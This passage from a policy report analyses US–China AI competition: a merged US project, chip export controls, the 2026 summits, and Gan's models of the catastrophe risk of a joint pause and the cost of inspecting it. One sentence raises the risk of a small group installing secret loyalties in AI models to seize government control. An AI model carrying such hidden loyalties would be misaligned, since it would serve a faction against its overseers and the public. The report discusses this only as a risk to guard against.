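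The effect on China is harder to predict. China might merge its own projects in response, and might do so more efficiently than the United States. It might also try harder to steal the American project's models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the American project's chip supply. Bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas could also slow the American project. Even if its lead grew, officials who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to stop.

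A single merged project could be easier to protect, because it would have fewer separate security systems and better access to government help. But it would also be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more employees and buildings to protect than the original companies combined. Forethought therefore thinks merging is more likely to stop less capable thieves from stealing AI than to stop China.

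Its strongest objection is that a single project would concentrate too much power. Outsiders would have fewer experts to help them notice abuse, and the project wouldn't need to sell its best AI to keep up with competitors. A small group could install secret loyalties in the models or use them to seize control of the government. Rules could reduce these risks, but a project that powerful might be able to ignore the rules.

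Only the US government could realistically force such a merger among American companies. Antitrust law normally works against monopolies, so the government would have to make an exception or take control itself. Forethought mentions a milder alternative: companies stay separate but need a central body's approval to train much more capable AI. This would be a common rule of the kind Gan describes and would preserve some checks on each company's power.

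### Using export controls to buy time

With export controls, the United States can try to lengthen its lead by limiting China's access to chips, instead of asking its own companies to slow down and use up that lead. The controls don't restrict American companies' research, so those companies can keep racing each other as before.

Gan calculates how much extra time different restrictions might provide, representing chip controls as slower research by the follower and better security at American companies as less copying.

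| Change | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe if the leader still pauses for 12 months | If it uses all the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
| Follower's own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Follower copies at half the rate | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

In all three cases, most of the benefit comes from a longer pause, not from the restriction itself. Without a common rule, American companies would be more likely to use the extra months to compete with each other.

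Security gains about twice as much time as chip controls in this example, but Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost or how easy it would be to achieve, so the result doesn't show that security is the better policy. The result also depends on the follower relying heavily on copying. If it relied on copying less, limits on China's computing power would have a larger effect by comparison.

The US government enforces the chip controls, but it needs help from the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, and it has to catch smugglers. Companies control much of their own security, and they have good commercial reasons to stop both Chinese and American competitors from copying their work. Stronger security could therefore extend the leader's advantage in both races.

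Export controls can also make cooperation harder. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Chinese officials who already suspect the United States wants permanent superiority may see such measures as confirmation.

### Talks between the United States and China

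An agreement with China could slow both races without changing who leads either. So far, the two governments have agreed to talk and to take some precautions, but not to slow AI development.

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to create a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the governments did not make clear which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from getting worse.

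The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

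These measures may make an accidental war less likely, but they don't give any company a reason to slow down. No outside body enforces them, so each government would have to keep its own promises and find some way to check the other's.

A pause by both countries could lower the risk much further than an American pause alone, because it can last longer without either country falling behind. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 29% for an American pause alone. A 24-month joint pause lowers it to 7%, and a 36-month joint pause to 2.3%. These figures again assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If it continues until both finish, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is still 79%.

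Both governments would be tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own research and both are back in a race. With a chance *p* of timely discovery, cheating stops being worthwhile when:

3.2 − 2.2*p* ≤ 2.5

This requires *p* to be at least 32%, so inspectors wouldn't have to find every violation. But at 32%, a secret advance would still succeed about two times in three, and a government worried about military defeat might want much better odds.

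Inspections also become harder as the pause continues. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a cheating follower could catch the paused leader more quickly. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors would have to check more often to detect cheating in time, and eventually the inspections would cost more than the countries gained from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the beginning.

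Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. They give some idea of the difficulty facing the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. If the countries also had to do equal amounts of safety research, cooperation would become more valuable, and the limit in the main example would rise from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that countries' incentives to join an agreement may depend heavily on the gap between the leading country and the next one. A leader that is far ahead may think it can win without an agreement, while the follower may fear that a pause would lock in its disadvantage. But if the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Gan finds that no agreement would then hold at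 the original inspection cost.

Export controls may annoy China and make negotiations harder, but a large American advantage in computing power would give the United States more time to respond if China broke an agreement. Removing the controls as part of a deal could therefore make the deal harder to enforce.

The countries would also have to decide who does the checking. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a technical body with staff from some of the participating countries. The body's inspectors might have to watch research as well as data centres, because new methods for spreading training across many locations could make a secret project harder to detect.

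An agreement with China would also require a common rule at home. If the United States promised to pause, it would have to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and every other American developer at the same time. The White House Accord doesn't give the government that power. Without a law that does, Chinese negotiators would have little reason to believe an American promise, even if the president meant it.
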